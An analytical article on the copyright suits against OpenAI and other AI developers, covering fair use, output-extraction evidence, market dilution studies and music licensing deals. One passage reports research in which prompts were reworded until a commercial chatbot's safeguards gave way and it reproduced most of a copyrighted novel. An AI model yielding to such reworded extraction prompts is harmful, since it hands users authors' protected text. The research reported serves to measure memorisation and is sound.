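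Lee (2025), a law professor, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that university researchers, rather than companies, invented the practice of training on huge collections of text, after they found that larger and more varied datasets produced better models. Lee takes this as support for the view that developers copy in order to build a new technology. The brief quotes the Second Circuit's statement, in a case about a digital library, that "an invaluable contribution to the progress of science" does not make a use transformative. The history of training shows that developers had a technical reason to copy so much, but it can't show why a company chose particular books or what it wanted its commercial model to write.

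### The case for substitution

In their brief, the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs try to provide evidence of that choice. They focus on Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to lead its work on writing quality. In 2025, almost two years after George R.R. Martin sued the company, Gogineni tweeted that his "research mission" was for GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's series. The plaintiffs say he knew that the models would displace writers and considered this "acceptable economic disruption".

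Gogineni's tweets are the sort of evidence that was missing in the Meta case, where Judge Chhabria noted that the first factor might favour authors if a developer designed its model to create competing works. They are weaker evidence because he joined OpenAI years after the LibGen downloads and posted them after it had released all seven models in the case. They show what one senior employee hoped for, but are less useful for showing why others copied the books in 2018 and 2019. The authors also rely on a May 2020 statement by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. It would be better evidence because he made it just before the release of GPT-3, but most of it is redacted in the court's public file.

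The authors' other main argument is that OpenAI did not need these books. They say witnesses for OpenAI and Microsoft accept that a developer could build a working general model without *A Game of Thrones*. According to PayAuthors, the news plaintiffs make the same point about their articles. The authors point Judge Stein to his own 2001 decision in *Byrne v. BBC*, in which the BBC had recorded a copyrighted song for a programme on Irish politics. He did not treat the label "news reporting" as decisive and considered whether the BBC could have used something equally informative instead.

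OpenAI answers that using whole books was reasonable because it needed an enormous amount of text. But Google had a better reason to copy each book, since nobody can find a book through an index that leaves it out. One problem with the authors' argument is that a developer could lose on this point however original its purpose, because no single text is ever necessary for training. Judge Stein could avoid that result by asking whether OpenAI needed copyrighted books as a group. The authors say it could have trained on public domain works, but they also say that better prose made better models, which gives OpenAI a reason to want modern books.

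This factor also considers whether the use is commercial. The authors describe OpenAI as a business preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $1 trillion. OpenAI replies that the Supreme Court has found fair use even when companies made vast sums from the use, and that any one book contributed very little to OpenAI's income. It says it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview that it originally meant to shut down. The authors answer that OpenAI's founders had commercial ambitions from the start, and that Microsoft invested $1 billion in June 2019, while the downloading was under way. The use is plainly commercial today. Under *Campbell* and *Warhol*, how much that hurts OpenAI depends on how transformative the judge finds the training.

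### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

If ChatGPT regularly gave users the articles it was trained on, OpenAI could hardly claim that the training served a new purpose. Both sides therefore searched real conversations for copied text.

In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence, with identifying details removed. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' privacy. News Plaintiffs (2025) called that concern a pretext in a letter to the judge. On 13 November Wang refused to pause the order, PPC Land reports.

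OpenAI says its expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, or 1.2 per million conversations. The publishers' experts got similar results. They found 1.1 per million for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.2 for Ziff Davis, and fewer still for the two non-profit newsrooms. OpenAI says the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

The publishers object to the sample more than to the count. News Plaintiffs (2026) say in their motion for sanctions that they had to accept 20 million conversations because OpenAI misdescribed the other logs it could search. They also say that OpenAI made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. The Associated Press reported that the publishers rely on an OpenAI employee's testimony that they say contradicts the company's earlier statements (O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in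 *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The true rate could be higher if the missing conversations contained much more copying than the surviving ones, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they did.

The publishers also want the court to count more than verbatim copies. Before the search, their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of outputs would be relevant to their claims. OpenAI (2025) used that estimate to argue that handing over the sample was disproportionate. If the estimate applies to conversations, 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million would be relevant. Some might contain close paraphrases or answers drawn from an article. According to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), the publishers quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" rather than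 return a list of links. Such an answer can save someone a visit to a newspaper's website without repeating any of its sentences.

The rate of 1.2 per million is good evidence that people do not use ChatGPT to read old articles. It is weaker evidence about what the model can reproduce, because most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with the news. OpenAI's expert therefore also tested the model directly. Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced more than 68,000 outputs, none of which reproduced the text. He then used over 9,400 prompts to try to make the model copy 19 articles, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content.

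The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models and settings that ChatGPT's users can't reach. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles in the suit, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those partly recovered articles. OpenAI compares this with the 16% of a book that the plaintiffs' experts in the Google Books case pieced together from snippets. The comparison favours OpenAI, but the publishers' experts may have recovered far more than the average from a few articles.

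A word-for-word search also won't find every kind of copying. In October 2025, Judge Stein let the authors pursue claims over ChatGPT's outputs, relying on two outputs about Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). OpenAI had compared them with summaries of news articles, which he had earlier found too different from the originals to infringe (Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025)). The distinction makes sense because a summary of a novel repeats characters and plot that the novelist invented, while a reporter doesn't own the events in a news story. Lyrics are closer to fiction in this respect. The ruling only allowed the claims to continue, and OpenAI argues that the judge can decide whether training was fair without resolving them.

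### How much text can researchers extract?

Researchers outside the lawsuit have recovered much more, though mostly from other companies' models. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) studied models whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers divided books into passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was at least 50% for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Most models had memorised little of most books. In a later version of the study, the researchers got Llama to produce nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its opening words.

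Commercial chatbots have filters and refusal training that these downloadable models lack. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of these chatbots in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They asked each one to continue a short opening passage, and if it complied, they kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 returned 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8%, but only after the researchers reworded the prompt until it got past the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and returned 4% before refusing to continue.

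That result supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards work, although GPT-4.1 is not one of the seven models in the case. In both studies, the amount memorised depended heavily on the book and the model. Song generators have a related weakness. In *Bob's Confetti* (2025), Roh and colleagues gave Suno nonsense lyrics that sounded like the words of well-known songs, and it produced tracks with melodies and rhythms strikingly similar to those of the originals.

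Sag, who cites the study by Cooper and colleagues, argues that judges should measure transformation by what a model produces under realistic conditions. For the first factor, this seems right. A researcher who spends days getting a chatbot to reproduce a book learns what the model retains, but the developer did not build it to be used that way. OpenAI tested which passages its models were likely to reproduce and added them to a filter that screens the output, which suggests that the models could have produced copies but that the company did not want to distribute them. Lee, who generally defends training as fair, accepts that a developer with weak safeguards could lose on the training itself if its model routinely reproduced protected works.

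### Why retrieval needs its own answer

Retrieval makes its own copies, and *Warhol* requires the court to judge each challenged use separately, so OpenAI could win on training and lose on retrieval. OpenAI wants the two kept separate and, PayAuthors reports, complains that the publishers confuse training with Browse, which is what lets ChatGPT discuss current news. The publishers reply that both serve the purpose of delivering news to readers.

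OpenAI describes Browse as a research tool that extracts facts and writes an original answer with links to its sources. It says that more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain about are only search results containing a short snippet. When Browse does open a page, it gives the model an excerpt that users don't see, and it limits how many words from one source can appear in the answer. These limits help OpenAI more on the amount copied than on whether the purpose is new, because a summary of this morning's news may be all the reader wanted from the newspaper.

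OpenAI has a second defence for retrieval that does not depend on fair use. In March 2023 it announced the name of the program that fetches pages for Browse and explained that websites could block it by adding two lines to robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block the program. OpenAI says the delay gave it implied permission. The publishers answer that copyright is not an opt-out system, and that they objected through their terms of use and their lawsuits. Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the defence covers only copies made before each publisher blocked the program.

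A 2013 ruling from the same New York court could count against OpenAI. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, another judge rejected fair use for a service that scanned news websites and sent excerpts to paying clients. However, Meltwater's clients received the reporters' own sentences, while ChatGPT mostly writes new ones. The same difference would matter for music, because a chatbot that finds a lyric online and displays it in full gives users what the publisher sells.

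### GEMA v. OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mainly for GEMA, a music rights society, in its lawsuit against OpenAI over song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, had sued over nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht". ChatGPT had returned their lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests.

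The court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, even though the words existed only as numerical parameters, because a user could retrieve them with an ordinary prompt. Storing the lyrics in the model was therefore one act of copying, and showing them to users was another. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the users who typed the prompts. Anthropic argues the opposite in California. The court rejected GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. When the court issued the judgment, OpenAI could still appeal to a higher court in Munich.

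Judge Stein cannot find an answer on fair use in this ruling, because German law has no equivalent defence. A defendant must instead fit within one of a list of specific exceptions. The relevant exception allows copying for text and data mining (the automated analysis of works) unless the owner has reserved the right. The Munich judges accepted that this could cover copies made to prepare a training dataset, but held that it did not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there goes beyond analysis. They did not have to consider whether training has a new purpose, or weigh that purpose against harm to the market.

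An American judge who agreed that a model contains copies would still have to decide whether those copies were fair use. Judge Alsup assumed something similar about Claude in 2025 and still ruled for Anthropic on training. European courts also disagree about whether a model contains copies. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it.

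The German evidence may be more useful to American music publishers than the German law. GEMA's case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the seven models before Judge Stein, and GEMA did not need millions of prompts to obtain the lyrics. OpenAI's low figures for novels and news articles therefore can't show how often its models would reproduce a famous song when asked for its lyrics.

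## Do new AI-made works count as harm to the works a model was trained on?

US courts have not settled this question. In June 2025 two judges in the same San Francisco court took opposite views within two days, and no appeals court has decided the issue for generative AI. Publishers and music companies argue that AI-made books and songs reduce the income from the human-made works that developers copied to build their models. OpenAI replies that copyright has never protected authors from competition by new works that copy nothing from theirs.

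### Dilution and direct substitution

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for an existing detective novel and gets the whole text. The author loses a sale because the chatbot supplied the author's own words. This is direct substitution, and both sides agree that it counts as harm under the fourth factor.

Now suppose the chatbot writes a new detective novel, with its own plot, characters and sentences, and a reader buys it instead of a human author's novel. The author still loses a sale. Under the market dilution theory, a court should count this loss as well if the developer copied the author's book to train the model.

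The authors suing OpenAI need the theory because their evidence of direct substitution is weak. OpenAI's search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations found only 14 outputs that reproduced text from their books. The authors' expert, who deliberately tried to extract text, obtained 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). But OpenAI says only three of the excerpts he got from ChatGPT were longer than 300 words, and all three came from one George R.R. Martin book.

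### From the Copyright Office to the OpenAI case

The Copyright Office, the part of the Library of Congress that registers works and advises Congress, supported the theory in a pre-publication report on generative AI training in May 2025. The Office argued that the speed and volume of AI output could dilute the market for works like those in the training data. Authors would sell less, readers would have more trouble finding their books, and musicians would get a smaller share of royalty pools. The Office relied on the broad wording of the fourth factor, as the music groups later did, but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Judges can adopt the Office's reasoning if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

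Judge Chhabria developed the idea the next month in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the authors lost for lack of evidence. Publishers Weekly reported that he outlined three ways to argue market harm, and he treated dilution as separate from regurgitation, so a model could harm an author's market without reproducing a sentence. In a line that OpenAI now quotes, he thought it unlikely that AI-made books would "meaningfully siphon sales away from well-known authors" whose readers look for them by name. He worried more about new writers who might never get noticed.

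Judge Alsup had rejected the theory two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing books and held that this would make no difference, because the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. Better sales data would not have changed his ruling, but it could decide a case under Chhabria's approach. In a passage that later researchers quote, Chhabria said he would want to know whether AI-made and human-written books compete in the same markets, how much that competition reduces sales, and whether the effect is likely to grow.

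At least 44 of the 56 amicus briefs discuss dilution, according to a count that Kang cites, and only licensing comes up more often. The outside parties evidently think Judge Stein could rule either way on dilution.

### A worked example from streaming

Royalty pools are the clearest case of new tracks reducing the income of existing ones. In a hypothetical example, a streaming service pays copyright owners a fixed $100 million for 10 billion streams, all of human-made music, or 1 cent per stream. Listeners then add 1 billion streams of AI-made tracks. The service divides the same $100 million among 11 billion streams, so the rate falls to about 0.91 cents. The owners of the human-made music collect 9.1% less, even though people play it as often as before.

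The result depends on how listeners behave and how the service pays, as these variations show:

| What happens | Pool | Streams earning royalties | Rate per stream | Paid for human-made music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI-made tracks | $100 million | 10 billion | 1.00 cent | $100 million |
| Listeners add 1 billion AI streams | $100 million | 11 billion | 0.91 cents | $90.9 million |
| Listeners switch 1 billion of their streams to AI tracks | $100 million | 10 billion | 1.00 cent | $90 million |
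| Listeners add 1 billion AI streams and the pool grows by 10% | $110 million | 11 billion | 1.00 cent | $100 million |
| Listeners add 1 billion AI streams, but the service pays nothing for them | $100 million | 10 billion | 1.00 cent | $100 million |

Real services generally pay out a share of their revenue, so the royalty pool grows if AI tracks attract new subscribers. It seems unlikely to grow as fast as listening, since a subscriber who plays an extra hour a day pays the same monthly fee. If listeners switch from human-made tracks instead of listening more, the owners of those tracks lose slightly more money, even though the rate per stream stays the same. If the service refuses to pay for AI tracks, those owners keep the whole pool even when listeners switch.

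When AI tracks add to total listening, the streaming service pays stars the same reduced rate per stream as everyone else. Fame therefore does not protect a musician as it might protect a novelist such as John Grisham, so this theory of harm fits record labels better than it fits famous novelists.

However, the drop in the rate does not depend on how a model was trained. A billion extra streams of human-made rain sounds would lower the rate by the same amount, as would a billion extra streams of AI tracks from a model trained only on licensed songs. A label suing Suno would still have to connect its lost royalties to tracks that Suno's unlicensed copying made possible.

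### How much AI music do people play?

The upload figures that the music groups cite don't show whether AI-made tracks harm the works a model was trained on, because many tracks on any streaming service get few plays or none. Deezer said in June 2025 that fully AI-generated music made up about 0.5% of its streams.

Deezer estimated that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used bots to play a track repeatedly and collect the royalties. It later raised the estimate to up to 85% for all of 2025. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments.

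A 0.5% share of streams would cost the owners of human-made music $500,000 from a $100 million pool. If the service caught and excluded 70% of those streams as fraud, the loss would be about $150,000. As shares of the pool, both losses are far below the 9.1% in the illustration, and both are consistent with what Universal told investors in March 2026, that it saw no material dilution of royalties.

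The labels can fairly point out that the listening figure comes from one fairly small service and dates from mid-2025, before uploads doubled and song generators improved. They can also argue from the trend, because the statute refers to the *potential* market. But they can't count streaming fraud as straightforward dilution. Fraud takes money from musicians when services miss it, but bots can play human-made tracks just as easily, and bot plays involve no listeners whose tastes could have changed.

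### A study of 14,419 novels

The most detailed evidence for dilution concerns books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers include Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School. One of the five largest US publishers supplied daily sales figures. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of it.

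A fifth of the books fell into that class. They sold poorly on average, earning 11.3% of revenue over their launch periods, but their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 from about 80,000 sales.

The researchers then tested whether the market had grown enough to absorb these books. The number of titles with sales in a quarter rose 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue rose 8.9-fold, so average revenue for those titles fell by more than half. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and so by 2026 includes many older titles whose sales would have faded anyway.

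A fairer comparison covers each book's pre-orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale. On that measure, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven when counting only books with no detected AI text. The second result is the study's most important for the dilution theory, because it means that weak AI-made books were not simply lowering the average. In the eighth genre, fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, AI writing arrived last and was least common, and revenue per human-written book rose by 35%.

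The study also offers a partial parallel to streaming. Human-written books had a smaller lead over AI-made ones in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which pays from a common fund. But the sales data did not separate subscription reading from purchases, so the researchers couldn't measure what happened to those payments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associational, meaning that they do not prove AI caused the decline. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, which we would not expect if a steady increase in AI books were the cause. More human authors could also have entered the market, or readers could have changed their spending. Human-written books held 88% of the top 25 places in the months and genres with the least AI writing and 63% in those with the most. That difference looks more dramatic than it is, because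 the number of places is fixed and any book that enters the top 25 displaces another.

The human-written novels that earned less were also not the ones OpenAI took from LibGen. OpenAI downloaded those books in 2018 and 2019, and every novel in the sample came out in 2023 or later. The researchers accept that copyright law does not cover competition with books that the developer never copied, and they did not identify which company's model wrote the AI text. Their evidence supports the claim that AI-made books can crowd a market, but it can't show that copying *A Game of Thrones* reduced Martin's sales.

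### Why the authors can't use it

Tuhin Chakrabarty, the study's lead researcher, was also an expert witness for the authors suing OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to stop the plaintiffs from relying on the study and to strike a supplemental report by another of the plaintiffs' experts, Michael Lasinski. According to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Chakrabarty had failed to disclose a funding conflict, which he denies. The companies alleged that the plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for the research, which the plaintiffs and the researchers denied in sworn declarations.

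On 2 October 2026 the authors told the court that they would no longer rely on the paper. Four days later Judge Stein granted the companies' motion "without opposition" in a one-paragraph order. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report and bars them from relying* (2026) notes that he did not address the funding allegation or rule on any other evidence of market harm.

The order therefore keeps both the study and Lasinski's supplemental report out of the authors' class cases. Judge Stein did not find that the data were wrong, that the researchers hid anything, or that dilution falls outside the fourth factor. The authors may have given up the paper to avoid a fight over funding in the middle of summary judgment, and doing so is not an admission that the allegation was true. It is still a serious loss for them, because Chhabria ruled for Meta for lack of evidence like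 this.

### Have established authors lost sales?

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced authors who were already active before language models arrived, a conclusion less helpful to the plaintiffs. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows monthly e-book releases on Amazon rising from about 120,000 in late 2022 to between 140,000 and 150,000 during 2023, and faster after that. Books that looked AI-written from their previews had lower ratings and weaker sales.

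Both studies could be right, since readers may stay loyal to novelists they know while newcomers earn less from each release. That would fit Chhabria's prediction, but it would complicate the case for Martin, Grisham and Jodi Picoult, the established novelists who are asking Judge Stein for a ruling.

OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, found no systematic decline in sales of the plaintiffs' books after OpenAI launched its products, and no statistically significant effect on their prices. He also compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI had not used for training, and again found no significant difference. This comparison is good at detecting harm to the particular books that OpenAI copied but bad at detecting dilution, because many AI-made novels would take readers from both groups alike, leaving no difference between them.

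According to Entangled Text, Microsoft reported that print sales of 125 of the books, all published before 2017, fell more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot appeared. Book sales often drop steeply at first and then level off, so a slower decline is not surprising. Print figures also likely miss much of the effect, because AI-made fiction appears mostly as cheap e-books.

None of this evidence rules out dilution, but OpenAI says the authors have no sales analysis of their own to counter it. The authors point to AI-made books on Amazon without showing that anyone bought one instead of theirs. A group of entertainment unions offers the judge an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre authors would worry about the company "substituting for them on Amazon". That is evidence of what someone at OpenAI expected, but it doesn't establish that any author lost a sale.

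### Is dilution just ordinary competition?

OpenAI's main objection is legal, so it would apply even if the plaintiffs had perfect data. OpenAI argues that the fourth fair use factor covers only losses from substituting for an author's protected expression. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit accepted that a reader who finds one historical fact in a snippet might not buy the book, but it disregarded that loss because copyright doesn't protect facts. OpenAI says the same must apply to sales lost to an AI-made thriller that uses none of the plaintiffs' expression.

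Its closest precedent is *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision. Accolade copied the code of Sega's video games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court found the copying to be fair use and refused to let Sega use copyright to keep a competitor out of the market. Like a developer training a model, Accolade copied finished works internally and then sold new ones. But it needed functional information that copyright does not protect, and its handful of games could not flood the market. The decision also doesn't bind Judge Stein.

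*NXIVM v. Ross Institute* binds the judge. In that case, the Second Circuit said that judges should consider the effect of using the plaintiff's expression, rather than the effect of the defendant's work as a whole. OpenAI reads this as excluding dilution. But the defendants in *NXIVM* were critics of a training course, and any customers they drove away had read their criticism. Someone who buys an AI-made romance novel might otherwise have bought a human-written one to meet the same desire, so dilution looks more like substitution than the losses in *NXIVM* did.

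The Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition", and its brief warns that the theory could apply beyond AI because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". For example, a student might download fifty thrillers without paying, study their plots and write a bestseller that copies none of them. Publishers can already sue over the downloads. If dilution counts as harm, they could also cite the sales they lost to the student's book as evidence that the downloads were not fair use.

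Chhabria answered that scale makes the difference, since one student can't write enough thrillers to damage the market. OpenAI replies that if the law ignores a kind of loss, a larger amount of it still doesn't count. Human and machine work are also becoming harder to separate. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a writer who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, argues in the music publishers' case against Anthropic that most AI-generated works are "AI-assisted" works, with a person choosing what to make.

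The Foundation compares the music publishers' fears with Hollywood's alarm about video recorders in the 1970s. The Supreme Court allowed the recorders, and the studios later earned a fortune from video rentals. The parallel is weaker than it sounds, because people used the recorders to watch the studios' own films, while listeners can play an AI-made song without any songwriter earning money. The Foundation's other example, the composer John Philip Sousa's attack on player pianos and gramophones in 1906, partly supports the publishers, because Congress responded in 1909 by making the manufacturers of piano rolls and records pay composers a royalty.

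The law professors Rebecca Tushnet and Edward Lee go further and call the theory unconstitutional. According to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's supporters tell court "novel" fair use arguments put forward by music* (2026), they argue that it would stretch the copyright in individual songs to cover "entire genres". That overstates what the publishers would gain, because a publisher that won on dilution still couldn't stop a country singer, or a developer with a fully licensed model, from releasing country songs. But Tushnet and Lee are right that the statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", in the singular, and a fall in income across all country music is hard to assign to one lyric.

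### What publishers and music groups answer

Publishers and music groups reply, as the March brief did, that the wrong is the copying, not the competition. Chakrabarty and colleagues make the same distinction. It partly answers the worry about human authors, since a novelist who learns by reading bought or borrowed books has copied nothing and needs no fair use defence. The worry remains for a student who downloaded fifty thrillers, because downloading makes copies.

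The Association of American Publishers told Judge Stein that its members could lose income and visibility to AI-made books "built on the backs of their own works". In the Anthropic case, trade groups for music and publishing likewise said the real question was whether a company worth billions may systematically copy human work to generate material that displaces it. These arguments have some force under the fourth fair use factor, which requires a court to consider what would happen if every developer did the same. A large collection of novels might make a model capable of writing fiction, even though no single novel does.

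Authors who claim that AI-made novels dilute the market for their books must still show that the copying caused the harm. If a developer could have trained an equally capable fiction writer on licensed and public domain books, the AI-made novels would have appeared anyway, and their effect on sales would not be a result of the copying. This is awkward for the authors suing OpenAI, who say when discussing its purpose that it did not need their books. To prove dilution, they need to show the opposite, that books like theirs made the models better at writing competing books.

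Sag takes a middle position that would ease this problem of proof. He argues that copyright gives rights to individual owners and is "a poor fit for the speculative collective harms" that make up dilution. But he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. A model trained specifically to imitate one living author would be a strong candidate. In a 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, expert readers disliked ordinary chatbots' imitations of well-known writers. But when the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the readers preferred its imitations to those by professional writers. An author facing such competition could compare their own sales before and after it began, without having to prove what happened to a whole genre.

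## Does a market for training licences weigh against fair use?

Lost licence fees count as market harm and weigh against fair use if Judge Stein finds that training serves much the same purpose as the books and articles OpenAI copied. If he finds training highly transformative, under Second Circuit decisions he must disregard those fees, even if other developers are paying them.

In March, the music groups argued in RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that a developer who trains on songs without paying deprives the owners of a fee they could have charged. If every developer did the same, nobody would buy a licence. Unlike a dilution argument, this one doesn't require owners to show that any listener chose an AI-made song over a human-made one.

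### Texaco's photocopies

The leading precedent is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which publishers sued an oil company for photocopying journal articles. The publishers had little evidence that Texaco would otherwise have bought more subscriptions. But companies could already pay for photocopying through the Copyright Clearance Center, a non-profit that had sold permissions on publishers' behalf since 1978. The Second Circuit, whose decision binds Judge Stein, counted the fees Texaco had avoided as market harm and ruled for the publishers.

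The court counted only lost licence fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Novelists have long sold film rights, so a studio that films a novel without paying deprives the author of a traditional fee. A critic who quotes the novel in a hostile review causes no such loss, because novelists hardly ever sell licences for that. Training licences are too new to be traditional, so the authors and news publishers have to show that the market for them is reasonable or was likely to develop.

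The Second Circuit also thought that an owner has a stronger claim to payment when it is easier to pay. That helps OpenAI defend its earliest copying, because it downloaded books from LibGen in 2018 and 2019, years before the licences that copyright owners now cite. Texaco, by contrast, could have bought permission when it made its copies. The owners can answer that the statute protects *potential* markets, and that OpenAI kept releasing the models in this case until 2024, by which time it was paying some news publishers.

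### The circularity objection

AI companies object that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove:

1. A developer trains on a song and pays nothing.
2. The label says it has lost the fee it would have charged.
3. The developer owed that fee only if it needed permission.
4. It needed permission only if the training was not fair use.
5. The court still has to decide whether the training was fair use, so a judge who counts the fee as harm has assumed the answer.

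Without some limit, this reasoning would defeat every fair use defence. Acuff-Rose could have named a licence fee for 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" and claimed that fee as its loss. One of the three judges in *Texaco* dissented partly because he thought a real market in photocopying licences would form only if courts first rejected fair use.

The majority answered that the reasoning is circular only if a judge treats the unpaid fee as conclusive. A judge can avoid this by counting only markets that exist or are likely to develop, and by weighing the loss alongside everything else. This answer works well against an owner who invents a market for the lawsuit, but less well when buyers are paying because they don't know whether they need permission. In a joint statement published by STM, an association of academic publishers, the heads of four publishing and authors' groups warned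 that licensing partnerships "will not be fully realized" if broad fair use arguments succeed. They meant this as a reason to reject those arguments, but they also conceded that the size of the market depends on how courts rule.

Another Second Circuit rule favours OpenAI. A copyright owner cannot claim lost fees from a transformative use, even if it sells licences for that use. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small versions of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree a fee with their owner. The court refused to count the lost fee, mainly because the use was transformative. The music groups leave out this reason and describe the case as one in which the owner failed to show any market.

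The music industry's brief also quotes the 2014 *HathiTrust* decision, about a searchable library of scanned books. In that decision, the Second Circuit said that lost licensing revenue counts "only when the use serves as a substitute for the original", but the brief replaces "only" with an ellipsis. That changes the meaning, because the court was excluding fees lost to uses that do not substitute for the original.

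*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is a better precedent for the music groups. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit found this somewhat transformative but still ruled against TVEyes, because the licensing revenue that Fox could have earned outweighed the modest new purpose. The case differs from OpenAI's, though, because TVEyes showed subscribers Fox's own broadcasts, while ChatGPT mostly writes new text.

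Recent AI rulings follow the same pattern. Judges Alsup and Chhabria found training highly transformative and refused to count lost training fees. In *Ross*, where the RIAA and NMPA had backed Thomson Reuters, the Third Circuit found little transformation and did count lost fees, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). If Judge Stein finds training only partly transformative, he will have to decide how closely it resembles TVEyes's service, and the evidence of a working licensing market will matter most.

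### What music companies have licensed

Music companies had signed at least ten sets of AI agreements by late November 2026. The March brief lists those up to January, except Warner's with Suno. ElevenLabs (2026) announced its first agreement with a major label, Universal, on 10 September. The most recent agreement, between the AI company Sonilo and the independent distributor Symphonic, promises artists payment for training. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) notes that questions about royalties and consent remain open.

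| Date | Music company | AI company | Did it end a lawsuit? | What the companies disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Kobalt | ElevenLabs | No | Training on cleared songs, with parity between publishing and recordings |
| October 2025 | Publishing arms of the three majors | Musixmatch | No | Licences for lyrics |
| October 2025 | Universal | Udio | Yes | Subscription platform trained on licensed music |
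| October and November 2025 | Universal, then Warner | Stability AI | No | Joint work on tools for musicians |
| November 2025 | Warner | Udio | Yes | Licensed music creation service |
| November 2025 | All three majors | KLAY | No | Platform trained entirely on licensed music |
| November 2025 | Warner | Suno | Yes | Suno also took over Warner's concert platform, Songkick |
| January 2026 | Merlin, for independent labels | Udio | No | An agreement similar to the majors' |
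| September 2026 | Universal | ElevenLabs | No | Multi-year licence and a remix platform for fans |
| November 2026 | Symphonic | Sonilo | No | Payment to artists for training |

The public knows much less about what AI companies pay for music licences than about which companies have signed them. Universal and Warner have kept their financial terms with Suno and Udio confidential. The March brief cites an estimate that the market for AI training data was worth about $3.6 billion in 2025 and could reach $23 billion by 2034. That estimate covers training data in general, so it is little help in working out what anyone pays for songs.

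Suno's newest model could be the best evidence that licensing works. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, described the model as "trained from the ground up on licensed data" from partners, together with user data and the "learnings" the company had accumulated. If that is accurate, a developer can build a commercial song generator without taking recordings it has no permission to use. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that neither Suno nor Warner disclosed how many songs Warner supplied or whether artists could opt out.

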